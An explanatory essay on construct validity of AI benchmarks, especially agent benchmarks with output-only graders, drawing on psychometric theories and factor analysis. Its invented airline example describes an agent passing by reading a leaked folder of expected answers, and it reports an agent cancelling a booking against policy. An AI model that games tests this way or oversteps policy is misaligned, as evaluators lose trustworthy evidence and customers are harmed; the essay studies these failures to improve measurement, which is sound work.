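# Construct validity of AI benchmarks and the limits of graders that check only outputs

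## What an agent benchmark is and what its score is used to claim

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. Companies, universities and government institutes run AI systems on benchmarks and publish the scores. Readers take a high score as evidence that a system has some ability, such as solving mathematical problems, repairing software or following a company's rules. Nobody can observe the ability directly. Psychologists faced the same problem when testing personality, and the terms "construct" and "construct validity" come from their field. A construct is the ability or trait that a test's designers want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct.

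Older benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots) mostly posed a question and checked the reply. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools to run commands, browse websites or change records. Many agent benchmarks grade only the end result, such as an answer, a file or a changed database. An agent can sometimes produce the right result in a way the designers didn't intend, and a pass earned that way is weaker evidence of the ability being tested than it appears.

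### Phenomenon, task, metric and claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, the paper's word for the construct. It then looks at the claim that the benchmark's makers draw from the results.

Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to read a problem and write a short answer. The metric is exact match. A program compares the model's answer with the stored one, and the score is the share of problems where the two match.

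The same score can be used to support claims of different breadth. If a model gets 90 out of 100 grade-school maths problems right, someone could report that it solved 90% of these problems, that it can do grade-school maths, or that it can reason. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation to logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning.

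NAAIMES is a network through which nine countries and the European Union work on methods for testing advanced AI. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to define the "measurement construct" precisely before running an evaluation, partly because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards. The document's example of a construct is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, which is much narrower than "scientific ability".

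### The parts of an agent evaluation

Testing an agent requires an environment for it to act in, such as a database, code or a website, whereas a maths question requires only a model and an answer key. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 benchmarks, defines a task as an instruction paired with a starting state of the environment. Each attempt at the task is a trial.

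The agent usually works inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that isolates its actions from real systems. Designers choose what the agent can reach from the sandbox, which affects what they can test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that some existing sandboxes ran Python code securely but blocked the agent's access to the internet or file systems.

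An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a scaffold, the software that turns this text into actions, carries them out and returns the results to the model. Krsteski and colleagues count the scaffold as part of the agent because the same model can get substantially different results under different scaffolds. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point and warns that a restrictive scaffold can artificially cap performance. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, though headlines tend to attribute it to the model.

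A trial produces a transcript, which is the full record of messages, actions and tool results, and an outcome, which is the final output or state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Last comes the grader, the program, model or person that turns the attempt into a verdict. A task can have several graders, and then somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. With N checks that each return 0 or 1, an "all-pass" rule multiplies the results,

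S = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N,

so one failed check makes the whole trial a failure. A threshold rule instead passes the trial if some summary of the checks, for example their average, is high enough. The choice matters in practice. One benchmark of legal work in the *Messier* collection has 1,000 tasks and about 60 checks per task under an all-pass rule, and Krsteski and colleagues found that such scoring can report almost no successes even when many individual checks come out positive. Nobody can work back from S = 0 to which checks failed, or how many.

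These parts have access to very different information about the same trial. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, the agent reads the company's policy and talks with a customer played by a second language model. The agent can read or change the database only through tools, and it cannot see the annotation that lists the correct actions. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls or the database. When the conversation ends, the grader receives the final database and the agent's messages to the customer. The transcript also contains nearly everything else that happened, including which records the agent looked up and in what order, but the scoring rule uses only the messages from it.

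### Kinds of grader

An output-only grader receives only the agent's final answer, file or system state, while a process grader also examines the steps the agent took to reach it.

| Kind of grader | What it compares | Output only? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The final answer with a stored answer | Yes |
| Unit tests | The behaviour of the submitted code with the behaviour the tests require | Yes |
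| State check | The final database, files or settings with the expected ones | Yes |
| Secret string, or "flag" | The agent's answer with a string that the designers hid in the system | Yes |
| Model as judge | Whatever material the evaluators supply with written criteria or a reference answer | Depends on the material |
| Human | Whatever material the evaluators supply with written criteria or the person's own expertise | Depends on the material |

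GSM8K uses the first kind. SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests. It gives an agent a reported fault in a popular Python project, then runs the project's tests, and the repair passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, runs scripts after the task to inspect files, settings and database contents. Flags, which come from security contests, are hidden strings that the agent has to find. In an example from the documentation of *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, the agent searches a sandboxed system for such a string, and the scorer checks whether the agent's answer includes it.

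A reader cannot tell from the label "LLM judge" what the judge was given. The introductory example for *Inspect* asks a model where a character in a story will look for a missing object, and uses a model to grade only the final reply. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) gave one version of a judge the transcript and the log of tool calls, and gave another version the policy document as well. Im's two human annotators read the policy, the transcript and every tool call that changed data. Code can also grade the process; for example, Anthropic lists checks on which tools the agent called and how many turns it took.

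Of the 30 benchmarks in the table in *Messier*, 17 use only scripts for grading (including unit tests and state checks), six use model judges, four use exact match, one uses human graders, and two mix several kinds. These counts don't show how much of each attempt the grader receives.

Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated, and a grader that requires a particular sequence of steps will reject them. But NAAIMES describes how evaluators who decide to automate grading come under pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know.

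### An invented example: cancelling an airline booking

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle cancellations. Its policy allows a cancellation if the customer asks within 24 hours of buying the ticket, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. The agent must refuse all other requests. It has tools to look up a booking, cancel a booking and message the customer.

The benchmark contains two tasks. In the first, the customer bought the ticket six hours ago, so the expected final database shows the booking as cancelled. In the second, the customer bought the ticket three weeks ago and the flight is running normally. This customer is upset and asks more than once, but the expected final database is the same as the starting one.

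The cancellation tool works on any booking, whether or not the policy allows it, and real benchmarks have tools like this. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues built some rules into the tools, so that an unknown payment method returns an error, and left others for the agent to apply. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the airline policy in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, states twice that the booking system does not check the policy's cancellation rules. Im recorded a τ²-bench trial in which an agent cancelled a reservation against the policy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of business workflows, makes the general point that an operation can be technically available and still be wrong under the policy.

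After the conversation, the grader takes a fresh copy of the database, carries out the correct actions on it and compares the result with the database the agent left. If the two are identical, the agent passes. The real τ-bench reward has a second factor,

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the databases match and r_output is 1 if the agent told the customer every required fact. The invented example drops the second factor, so its grader sees a database and nothing else. It also has no separate grade for following the policy. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the τ²-bench airline tasks, does have one: a model judge assesses policy compliance and the benchmark records the verdict, but gives it zero weight in the score.

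### From matching databases to the ability to apply policy

People use scores of this kind to make claims about rule-following. Yao and colleagues present τ-bench as a test of whether agents follow the guidelines in a policy document, though they caution that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because its policy rules make it possible to measure "constraint adherence and safety-relevant behavior", and it describes success as the final database matching a target.

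For the airline agent, the reasoning from the match to the claim goes through these steps:

1. The final database matches the expected one. This is all the grader observes.
2. The agent therefore handled the request correctly. It cancelled the first customer's booking, or it refused the second customer and left the booking alone. This assumes that the expected database is right and that it captures everything the task required.
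3. It did so by applying the policy: it found the rule, looked up the time of purchase and the status of the flight, and worked out what the rule required.
4. It would do the same if the same customer came back with the same request.
5. It would do the same for other requests under this policy, including ones the benchmark does not contain.
6. The agent can therefore apply policy. By this point the claim covers other companies, other rules and real customers.

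Concluding from a grader's report of success that the agent did the task requires outcome validity, meaning that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Concluding from the agent's success at the task that it has the ability under test requires task validity, meaning that an agent can do the task if and only if it has that ability.

Evaluators can get evidence on the fourth step by running the task again. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that an agent passes all of k independent trials of a task. If it passes c trials out of n, the estimate for that task is

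pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark then averages the estimates over all tasks. An agent that passes the second airline task in six trials out of eight has a pass^1 of 6/8, or 75%. Its pass^2 is 15/28, about 54%, and its pass^4 is 15/70, about 21%. The similar-looking pass@k measures the chance of at least one pass in k trials, and for the same agent pass@2 is 27/28, about 96%. The difference was large in the original experiments: GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Repetition does nothing for the third step, since an agent can take the same unintended route eight times running.

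The evidence for the fifth step is the range of the tasks. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, which its makers wrote and checked by hand, and a reader has to judge how well they represent the requests an airline receives. The sixth step needs still more evidence, because all 50 tasks fall under a single policy.

A company might go further and let the agent handle cancellations without supervision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which released draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026, expects sound evaluation practices to inform decisions about buying and using AI systems. Researchers also combine scores from many benchmarks to make claims about whole kinds of work. Krsteski and colleagues take the best success rate any agent achieved on each task, average these rates within each benchmark, and then average the benchmarks within each group. From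 these averages, they report that function calling (choosing and invoking the right software tool) is largely saturated and that "enterprise workflows", a group that includes τ²-bench, remain the most challenging. A reader who takes this as a finding about office work has to accept a chain like the airline one for every benchmark in the average.

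## Four accounts of what makes a test valid

An airline that wants to infer from a matching database that "the agent can apply policy" needs to justify the steps in between. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what kind of justification a test needs. Four of their accounts are especially relevant to AI benchmarks, and they sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same agent.

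### Meaning from a network of laws

Testers commonly used to judge a test by how well its scores predicted a criterion, an independent measure that they cared about. But traits such as proneness to anxiety have no criterion that everyone accepts. A committee of the American Psychological Association, working from 1950 to 1954, introduced the term "construct validity" for tests of such traits. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, explained how researchers could establish construct validity.

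One of their examples is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Anyone can use the test to predict sweating without deciding what it measures. Claiming that it measures anxiety takes more evidence, because ambitious students might sweat over a failed exam too. In the example, scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations make academic ambition an unlikely explanation.

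Predictions like these come from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a system of laws that connects constructs to observations and to each other. A construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and at least some of those laws must involve things people can observe. For "the ability to apply policy", the network might include the laws that an agent with this ability gives the same decision when someone rewords the policy and also does well with another company's policy. Researchers have to agree on the network before they can agree on the evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same study can convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't.

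A failed prediction can mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the network is wrong, or that the experiment was flawed. Researchers may change the network, but then they need fresh data to test the new version. Otherwise they could rescue any test by adjusting the network to fit the results.

Validity on this account comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose a test of creativity has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and the researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity, and creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, squaring that correlation gives a tentative lower bound of 36%.

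Cronbach and Meehl also accept evidence other than correlations. They consider watching people work through a test one of the best informal ways to find out why scores differ. A researcher who did this with a US Navy aptitude test found that it involved two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl also think it naive to ask whether a test as a whole is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

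### A judgement on interpretation and use

Samuel Messick took this last idea further. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), which restates an account he published in 1989, defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people make of scores and the actions they base on them. An airline's score could therefore be valid for comparing two agents but not for deciding to let either work unsupervised.

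Messick divides the evidence into six aspects of a single concept. They carry over to the airline benchmark fairly directly:

| Aspect | What Messick includes | In the airline benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevant and representative tasks | Whether the tasks cover the kinds of request the policy governs |
| Substantive | Evidence that test-takers use the processes the theory describes | Whether the agent finds the rule and checks the time of purchase |
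| Structural | Scoring that reflects the structure of the construct | Whether correct cancellations should make up for wrongful ones |
| Generalisability | Interpretations that hold across tasks, settings and groups | Whether the result holds for other customers and other models |
| External | The expected relationships with other measures | Whether high scorers also do well on other tests of rule-following |
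| Consequential | The effects of using the scores | What happens to customers if the airline relies on the score |

The last row is the most controversial. Messick counts a bad consequence against validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement, for example if customers lose money because the benchmark never tested refunds. If an accurate test leads a company to replace its staff, he would treat that as a policy problem.

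### Underrepresentation and irrelevant variance

Messick names two main ways measurement goes wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Suppose an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and someone concludes that it reasons as well as a human expert. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems provide little evidence about any of these.

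Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something other than the construct. In a science exam with difficult wording, poor readers get lower scores than their knowledge deserves, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. A restrictive scaffold has the same effect on an agent. Construct-irrelevant easiness, by contrast, raises scores. Messick's examples are extraneous clues in a task's format and a reading passage that some test-takers already know well. For a language model, the equivalent is a benchmark question that was in its training data, since the model may recall the answer without working it out.

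One test can have both faults. People can also disagree about what is irrelevant, because that depends on the construct. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers included it in a broader construct called "mathematical power". Similarly, an agent might search its sandbox and find a file the designers forgot to protect. That may be the skill a security contest is meant to test, but it has nothing to do with applying policy in the airline benchmark.

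### An argument with stated steps

Evaluators rarely have time to gather every kind of evidence on Messick's list. Michael Kane, who developed his account in papers from 1992 to 2013, asks them to write down the inferences and assumptions that lead from a test-taker's performance to a conclusion or decision. An interpretation of the performance is valid if this argument is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, an early report on the method from the testing organisation ACT, the argument can end in a statement about the test-taker or in an action. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, describes arguments that run from a single observation to a final decision.

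The steps from "the final database matches" to "the agent can apply policy" form an argument of this kind. Writing them out shows an evaluator where to spend effort. The assumption that the agent consulted the policy needs much more checking than the comparison of the two databases. A company that plans to let the agent work alone must also add assumptions about real customers to the argument.

In 1992 Kane examined seven assumptions behind an example test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick thought Kane had missed another assumption, that a total score can reasonably let strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. An airline benchmark that averages over tasks has the same gap, because permitted cancellations can offset wrongful ones in an agent's score. Messick's general objection is that an author may not notice gaps in an argument, and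 his six aspects work as a checklist for finding them.

### A cause behind the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this development. For them a test is valid for measuring an attribute if two conditions hold:

1. The attribute exists.
2. Variations in the attribute cause variations in the scores.

A thermometer meets both conditions. Temperature exists, and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. The thermometer would still measure temperature if nobody had ever compared it with another instrument or used it to make a decision.

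On this account, validity is a fact about the test and the attribute, and doesn't depend on how people interpret the scores or on the consequences of using them. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh say in *Validity and Truth* that theorists had given a lot of attention to how we can know whether a test is valid, how to investigate it and when to use the scores, but little to what "valid" means. Borsboom (2006) also criticises the use of "construct validity" as a catch-all for many measurement problems in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*.

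The causal account gives correlations a smaller role. If larger language models do better than smaller ones at both mathematics and trivia, trivia scores will correlate with mathematical ability across models. But a trivia quiz would still not measure mathematical ability, because that ability does not produce a model's answers about football or film. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the processes through which an attribute affects scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

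### A copied answer and a lucky one

In the invented airline benchmark, one customer asks to cancel a ticket bought three weeks ago but has no valid reason. Suppose the designers accidentally left the expected final databases in a folder that agents can read. A copying agent opens the folder, sees that this booking should stay as it is, and refuses the request without reading the policy.

A mistaken agent doesn't open the folder. It misreads the policy and concludes that customers can never cancel tickets under $200. This ticket cost $150, so the agent refuses to cancel it. The benchmark's other customer bought a ticket six hours ago for $400, and the mistaken agent correctly cancels that booking, so it passes both tasks, as the other agent does.

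One undeserved pass does not make a test invalid on any of the four accounts, since every test has some errors. The accounts differ on what follows if agents often pass in these ways.

All four accounts give reason to doubt a score that comes from copying. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case, the coaching of pupils for intelligence tests. The test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves the pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but a poor one if it improves only the scores. The copying agent resembles the pupil who learned only to take the test. Its score will probably fall when somebody removes the folder, and it may do badly on another company's policy. An evaluator who relies on correlations has to run those tests to find out. If several benchmarks leak their answers, the same agents may do well on all of them, and the scores will agree because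 of copying.

Under Messick's account, the evaluator does not have to wait for a second benchmark, because the transcript shows the agent opening the folder. The folder is an extraneous clue that makes the task easier in a way unrelated to policy. For Kane, copying breaks the inference from "it handled the request correctly" to "it applied the policy", and also the argument for using the agent at work, where no folder of answers exists. Borsboom and colleagues ask what caused the scores to differ. If agents pass or fail depending on whether they open the folder, differences in their ability to apply policy are not causing the differences in their scores.

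The mistaken agent is a harder case. Its results so far are what a researcher using Cronbach and Meehl's network would expect from an agent that understands the policy. A new task in which a customer wants to cancel a $150 ticket bought six hours ago would distinguish the two, because the mistaken agent would refuse and fail. But if an agent's faulty reasoning gave the right result in every situation the network covers, no prediction would fail, unless the network also included a law about how such agents reach their decisions.

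Messick's substantive aspect covers this case, because he asks for evidence that test-takers use the processes the theory describes. The transcript would show that this agent used a rule that isn't in the policy. The two tasks also underrepresent the construct, since neither involves a cheap ticket that the customer is allowed to cancel.

On Kane's account, the verdict depends on what the airline claims. If it claims only that the agent left the database in the right state in these two tasks, the claim holds, because it requires no assumption about the agent's reasoning. If it claims that the agent applies the policy, the claim is false. An intermediate claim would be that the agent will leave the database in the right state for future customers. That claim isn't about reasoning either, but it fails because some of those customers will have cheap tickets.

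The causal account is the most lenient here. Agents that understand the policy pass both tasks, and agents that misunderstand it pass only some of the time, depending on what they misunderstand. Differences in understanding still cause differences in scores, so the mistaken agent's pass counts as an error in a valid test. But a benchmark can meet Borsboom and colleagues' definition across a group of agents and still mislead an airline that has to decide about one of them.

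### Freiesleben's case for networks

Psychologists designed these accounts for people. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares them as foundations for claims about language models. He treats Messick's and Kane's as one "inferential" account, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Researchers use benchmark scores to attribute capabilities such as reasoning to language models. Readers understand these words as they would for a person, and expect related abilities too. The claims therefore need a theory that connects scores to capabilities.
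2. The causal account requires the capability to exist inside the model and to cause the scores. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris or the addition of numbers, and not for anything as broad as reasoning.
3. Weaker versions of the causal account don't help. One could refuse to attribute capabilities to models at all, but such language is useful for describing and predicting what they do. One could instead say that a capability is just a pattern of behaviour, but behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't cause behaviour on another, so only a network of associations remains.
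4. The inferential account makes no claim about what exists inside the model, but it offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.
5. The nomological account gives the construct a meaning without requiring it to exist as a part of the model.
6. It is therefore the best available foundation for current research on the capabilities of language models.

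Freiesleben wants researchers to design the network before the benchmark. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted model of human cognitive abilities that divides broad capabilities into narrow tasks. Researchers would build a benchmark for each reasoning task, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and take a weighted average of the scores. They would then check whether this average relates to other capabilities as the theory predicts. For example, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

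Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which conflicts with the theory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the theory does not fit language models, and we cannot tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for validating them are still immature. He admits that a network for language models may differ from the human one.

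### Replies from the other three accounts

A defender of the causal account can point out that Freiesleben's complaint is about evidence. If nobody knows whether reasoning exists inside a language model, then nobody knows whether a reasoning benchmark is valid, but that is no reason to make "valid" mean something easier to establish. Borsboom and colleagues explicitly separate what validity means from how to establish it, and insist that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a capability that causes the scores will also produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for validity. If no such capability exists, the agreement still gives researchers some reason to use words like "reasoning".

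This answer is reasonable for someone choosing which words to use, but less satisfactory for someone who needs to know how an agent got its score. Freiesleben requires the test items to be independent of the models tested, which rules out the leaked folder, but statistical checks on scores may not reveal it. His procedure is narrower in this respect than Cronbach and Meehl's original proposal, which included watching people work.

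Messick's supporters have a different complaint, that Freiesleben understates what the inferential account requires. Messick wants a theory of the domain to guide the choice of tasks and the scoring, models of the processes behind the answers, and comparisons of scores with related and unrelated measures. He even describes the intended consequences of testing as strands in the construct's nomological network. An evaluator who followed him would have to say a good deal about what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben's point is weak against Messick but stronger against Kane, whose method starts from whatever interpretation somebody proposes.

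Defenders of Kane's account can reply that many people who use benchmarks don't need a theory of reasoning. An airline wants to know how often an agent will wrongly cancel bookings, and it can check this against records from supervised use. Freiesleben partly concedes the point, noting that researchers have already used the inferential approach for narrower constructs such as weather forecasting. He would use more of it if attention shifted to the legal and ethical uses of scores. His conclusion therefore applies only to broad capabilities whose meaning is disputed.

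Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures with a nomological network, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result. Freiesleben expects AI researchers to find this easier because they can run the same model on hundreds of tasks, which psychologists can't ask of a volunteer. That solves the shortage of data, but researchers would still need a theory of how capabilities relate to one another in language models, and the theory of human capabilities is only a starting point.

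Freiesleben's argument works better as advice on how to define a broad capability before testing it than as an account of what validity is. The four accounts are also easier to combine than they seem in the debate. Freiesleben mentions a proposal to use networks for the theory, inferential methods for practical use and causal explanations where researchers can find them.

### Fitting the evidence to the claim

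Salaudeen and colleagues offer a practical framework of this mixed kind. They first sort the claims people want to make by whether the object of the claim is a criterion or a construct. An evaluator can directly measure a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook, but not a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then checks whether the benchmark measured the object of the claim. If it measured something else, the evaluator works out whether the inference from that measurement to the claim is direct or depends on a construct in between.

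The further the claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Success on Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, because the two overlap, and much weaker evidence of expert-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues always require content validity (the tasks cover the relevant cases) and external validity (the result holds in other settings). Other kinds of evidence become important for particular claims, as three claims about the airline agent illustrate:

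| Claim | Object | Most important additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the right database on requests like those tested | The criterion the benchmark measured | None, if the requests and setting are the same |
| It will make few wrongful cancellations with real customers | A different criterion | A comparison of benchmark scores with errors in real use |
| It can apply policy | A construct | Signs that scores follow the structure of the ability, agree with other tests of it and differ from tests of unrelated abilities |

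They disagree with Messick about terminology, since they keep several forms of validity separate instead of placing them all under construct validity. They can therefore accept a test that predicts something useful even if nobody can define the construct behind it. They agree with Freiesleben that a nomological network is vital for claims about constructs, and they say the field still lacks an explicit one for AI.

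Their main worked example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim they consider is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects. This claim has decent support, because experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts. The questions may still leave out some topics, and the results may not carry over to other formats. A broader claim isn't limited to multiple choice, and the broadest is that AI systems have general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond current human specialisation. GPQA can be useful even if it doesn't support the broadest claim, because somebody may need only the narrowest one.

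Validity also matters to governments. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the higher-risk category have more obligations. If the benchmarks do not measure that risk, the classification may give a false sense of security.

The framework requires the least evidence when a claim covers only what the benchmark measured. Salaudeen and colleagues consider criterion and construct validity trivially satisfied in that case, and ask for evidence of external validity only if the claim has to hold in a different context. An evaluator who doesn't know about a leaked folder has no reason to think the contexts differ. The copying agent's score would then appear to support the claim that it handles requests like those tested, even though it might fail new requests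 of the same kind once the folder was gone.

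## Testing whether AI benchmarks measure the ability they name

An evaluator who suspects that an agent copied its answers can remove the answers and run the agent again. Most doubts about what a score measures are harder to settle, and researchers usually have to collect several kinds of evidence and check whether they support the same conclusion.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence comes from comparing the tasks with a description of the ability. Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on AIME questions is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

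Predictive evidence shows whether benchmark scores predict later performance. An airline could test ten AI agents on a benchmark, let each one handle real requests under supervision for a month, and check whether the high scorers made fewer wrongful cancellations.

Convergent evidence is agreement between a test and other tests of the same ability. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement, or none, with tests of other abilities. Larger language models tend to do better than smaller ones on most benchmarks, so convergent evidence is easy to get. A benchmark of policy-following therefore needs discriminant evidence too.

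Bean and colleagues also recommend studying the errors. If agents fail the airline tasks because they misread the policy, that supports the benchmark. But if they fail because the booking tool rejects their date format, the benchmark is partly measuring something else.

### Comparing abilities and methods

Two tests can agree only because they use the same method. For example, two questionnaires may correlate because some people agree with any statement. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods, then compare all the correlations.

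Suppose an airline tests 40 models on applying policy and on calculating refunds. It measures each ability with a written quiz and with agent tasks that a program grades by checking the database. These are the (invented) correlations across the 40 models:

| | Policy quiz | Refund quiz | Policy agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund quiz | 0.35 | | |
| Policy agent tasks | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| Refund agent tasks | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

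Campbell and Fiske would check three things here:

1. Measures of the same ability by different methods should correlate well above zero. They do, at 0.55 for policy and 0.60 for refunds.
2. Those two correlations should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither ability nor method. They are, since the latter are 0.25 and 0.30.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different abilities measured by the same method. The two quizzes correlate at only 0.35, but the two sets of agent tasks correlate at 0.70, so the benchmark fails this check.

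(With three or more abilities, they would also ask whether the abilities relate to each other in the same pattern under every method.)

Something about the agent tasks other than policy or refunds is making the models' scores differ. The scaffold may suit some models better, or some may have found an answer file that both sets of tasks expose. The table doesn't show which, so someone has to read the transcripts. But an evaluator who had looked only at the two policy measures would have seen a correlation of 0.55 and probably been satisfied.

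### One ability behind many scores

With dozens of benchmarks, researchers summarise the correlations using a factor model. The simplest version has one ability:

score = item mean + loading × ability + error

or, for model i on item j,

x_ij = μ_j + λ_j θ_i + ε_ij.

An item can be a single question or a whole benchmark. The terms are:

- **Item mean (μ_j):** the score of an average model on the item, which reflects how easy the item is.
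- **Ability (θ_i):** the model's position on the hidden trait. Nobody observes it, so researchers choose a scale, usually with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- **Loading (λ_j):** how much the score rises when ability rises by one unit. An item with a loading of zero reveals nothing about the ability.
- **Error (ε_ij):** everything else that affected this score, including luck, faulty answer keys and skills that only this item requires.

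If a benchmark has a mean of 60 and a loading of 12, a model with an ability of 1.5 should score 60 + 12 × 1.5 = 78. If it scores 74, the error is −4. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5, ability accounts for 12² / (12² + 5²) = 144/169, or about 85%, of the variance in scores. The standardised loading is the loading divided by the total standard deviation, 12/13, or about 0.92.

The model makes a prediction that researchers can test. If one ability is all that the items share, the correlation between any two items equals the product of their standardised loadings. Now take the four measures in the airline table and divide them into two pairs. Multiplying the two correlations gives the product of all four loadings, so the answer should be the same however we pair them up. It isn't:

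- the two quizzes, and the two sets of agent tasks: 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245
- the two policy measures, and the two refund measures: 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.330
- the two pairs that share neither ability nor method: 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075

Chance will produce some differences in a sample of 40 models, but if these correlations are accurate, a single ability can't explain them.

Real benchmarks often come much closer to the one-factor pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. By the product rule, any two of them should correlate at more than 0.57. The paper treats this as both strong evidence of a general capability and a limitation of current evaluation, because many benchmarks appear to measure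 the same thing. The results provide plenty of convergent evidence but very little discriminant evidence that the benchmarks measure different abilities.

Other analyses find a little more structure. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, studied 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a small number of factors captured most of the pattern. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 5,055 models' answers to 858 individual questions from six benchmarks, rather than total scores. The analysts chose three factors because that structure stayed stable when they split the data at random. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, loads most strongly on the third factor, which is some discriminant evidence in its favour. The same analysis put confidence intervals around each model's abilities and found no decisive ranking among the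 leading models.

### Separating ability from model size

Factor analysis can show that benchmark scores rise and fall together, but not why. Suppose several benchmarks, on subjects from arithmetic to films, each correlate at 0.85 with model size. If size is all they have in common, any two will correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. A one-factor model would fit these scores perfectly, and researchers might call the factor "general ability" even though it only reflects model size.

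In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that this happens in practice. He starts from the premise that social scientists and computer scientists have each built half of the right model.

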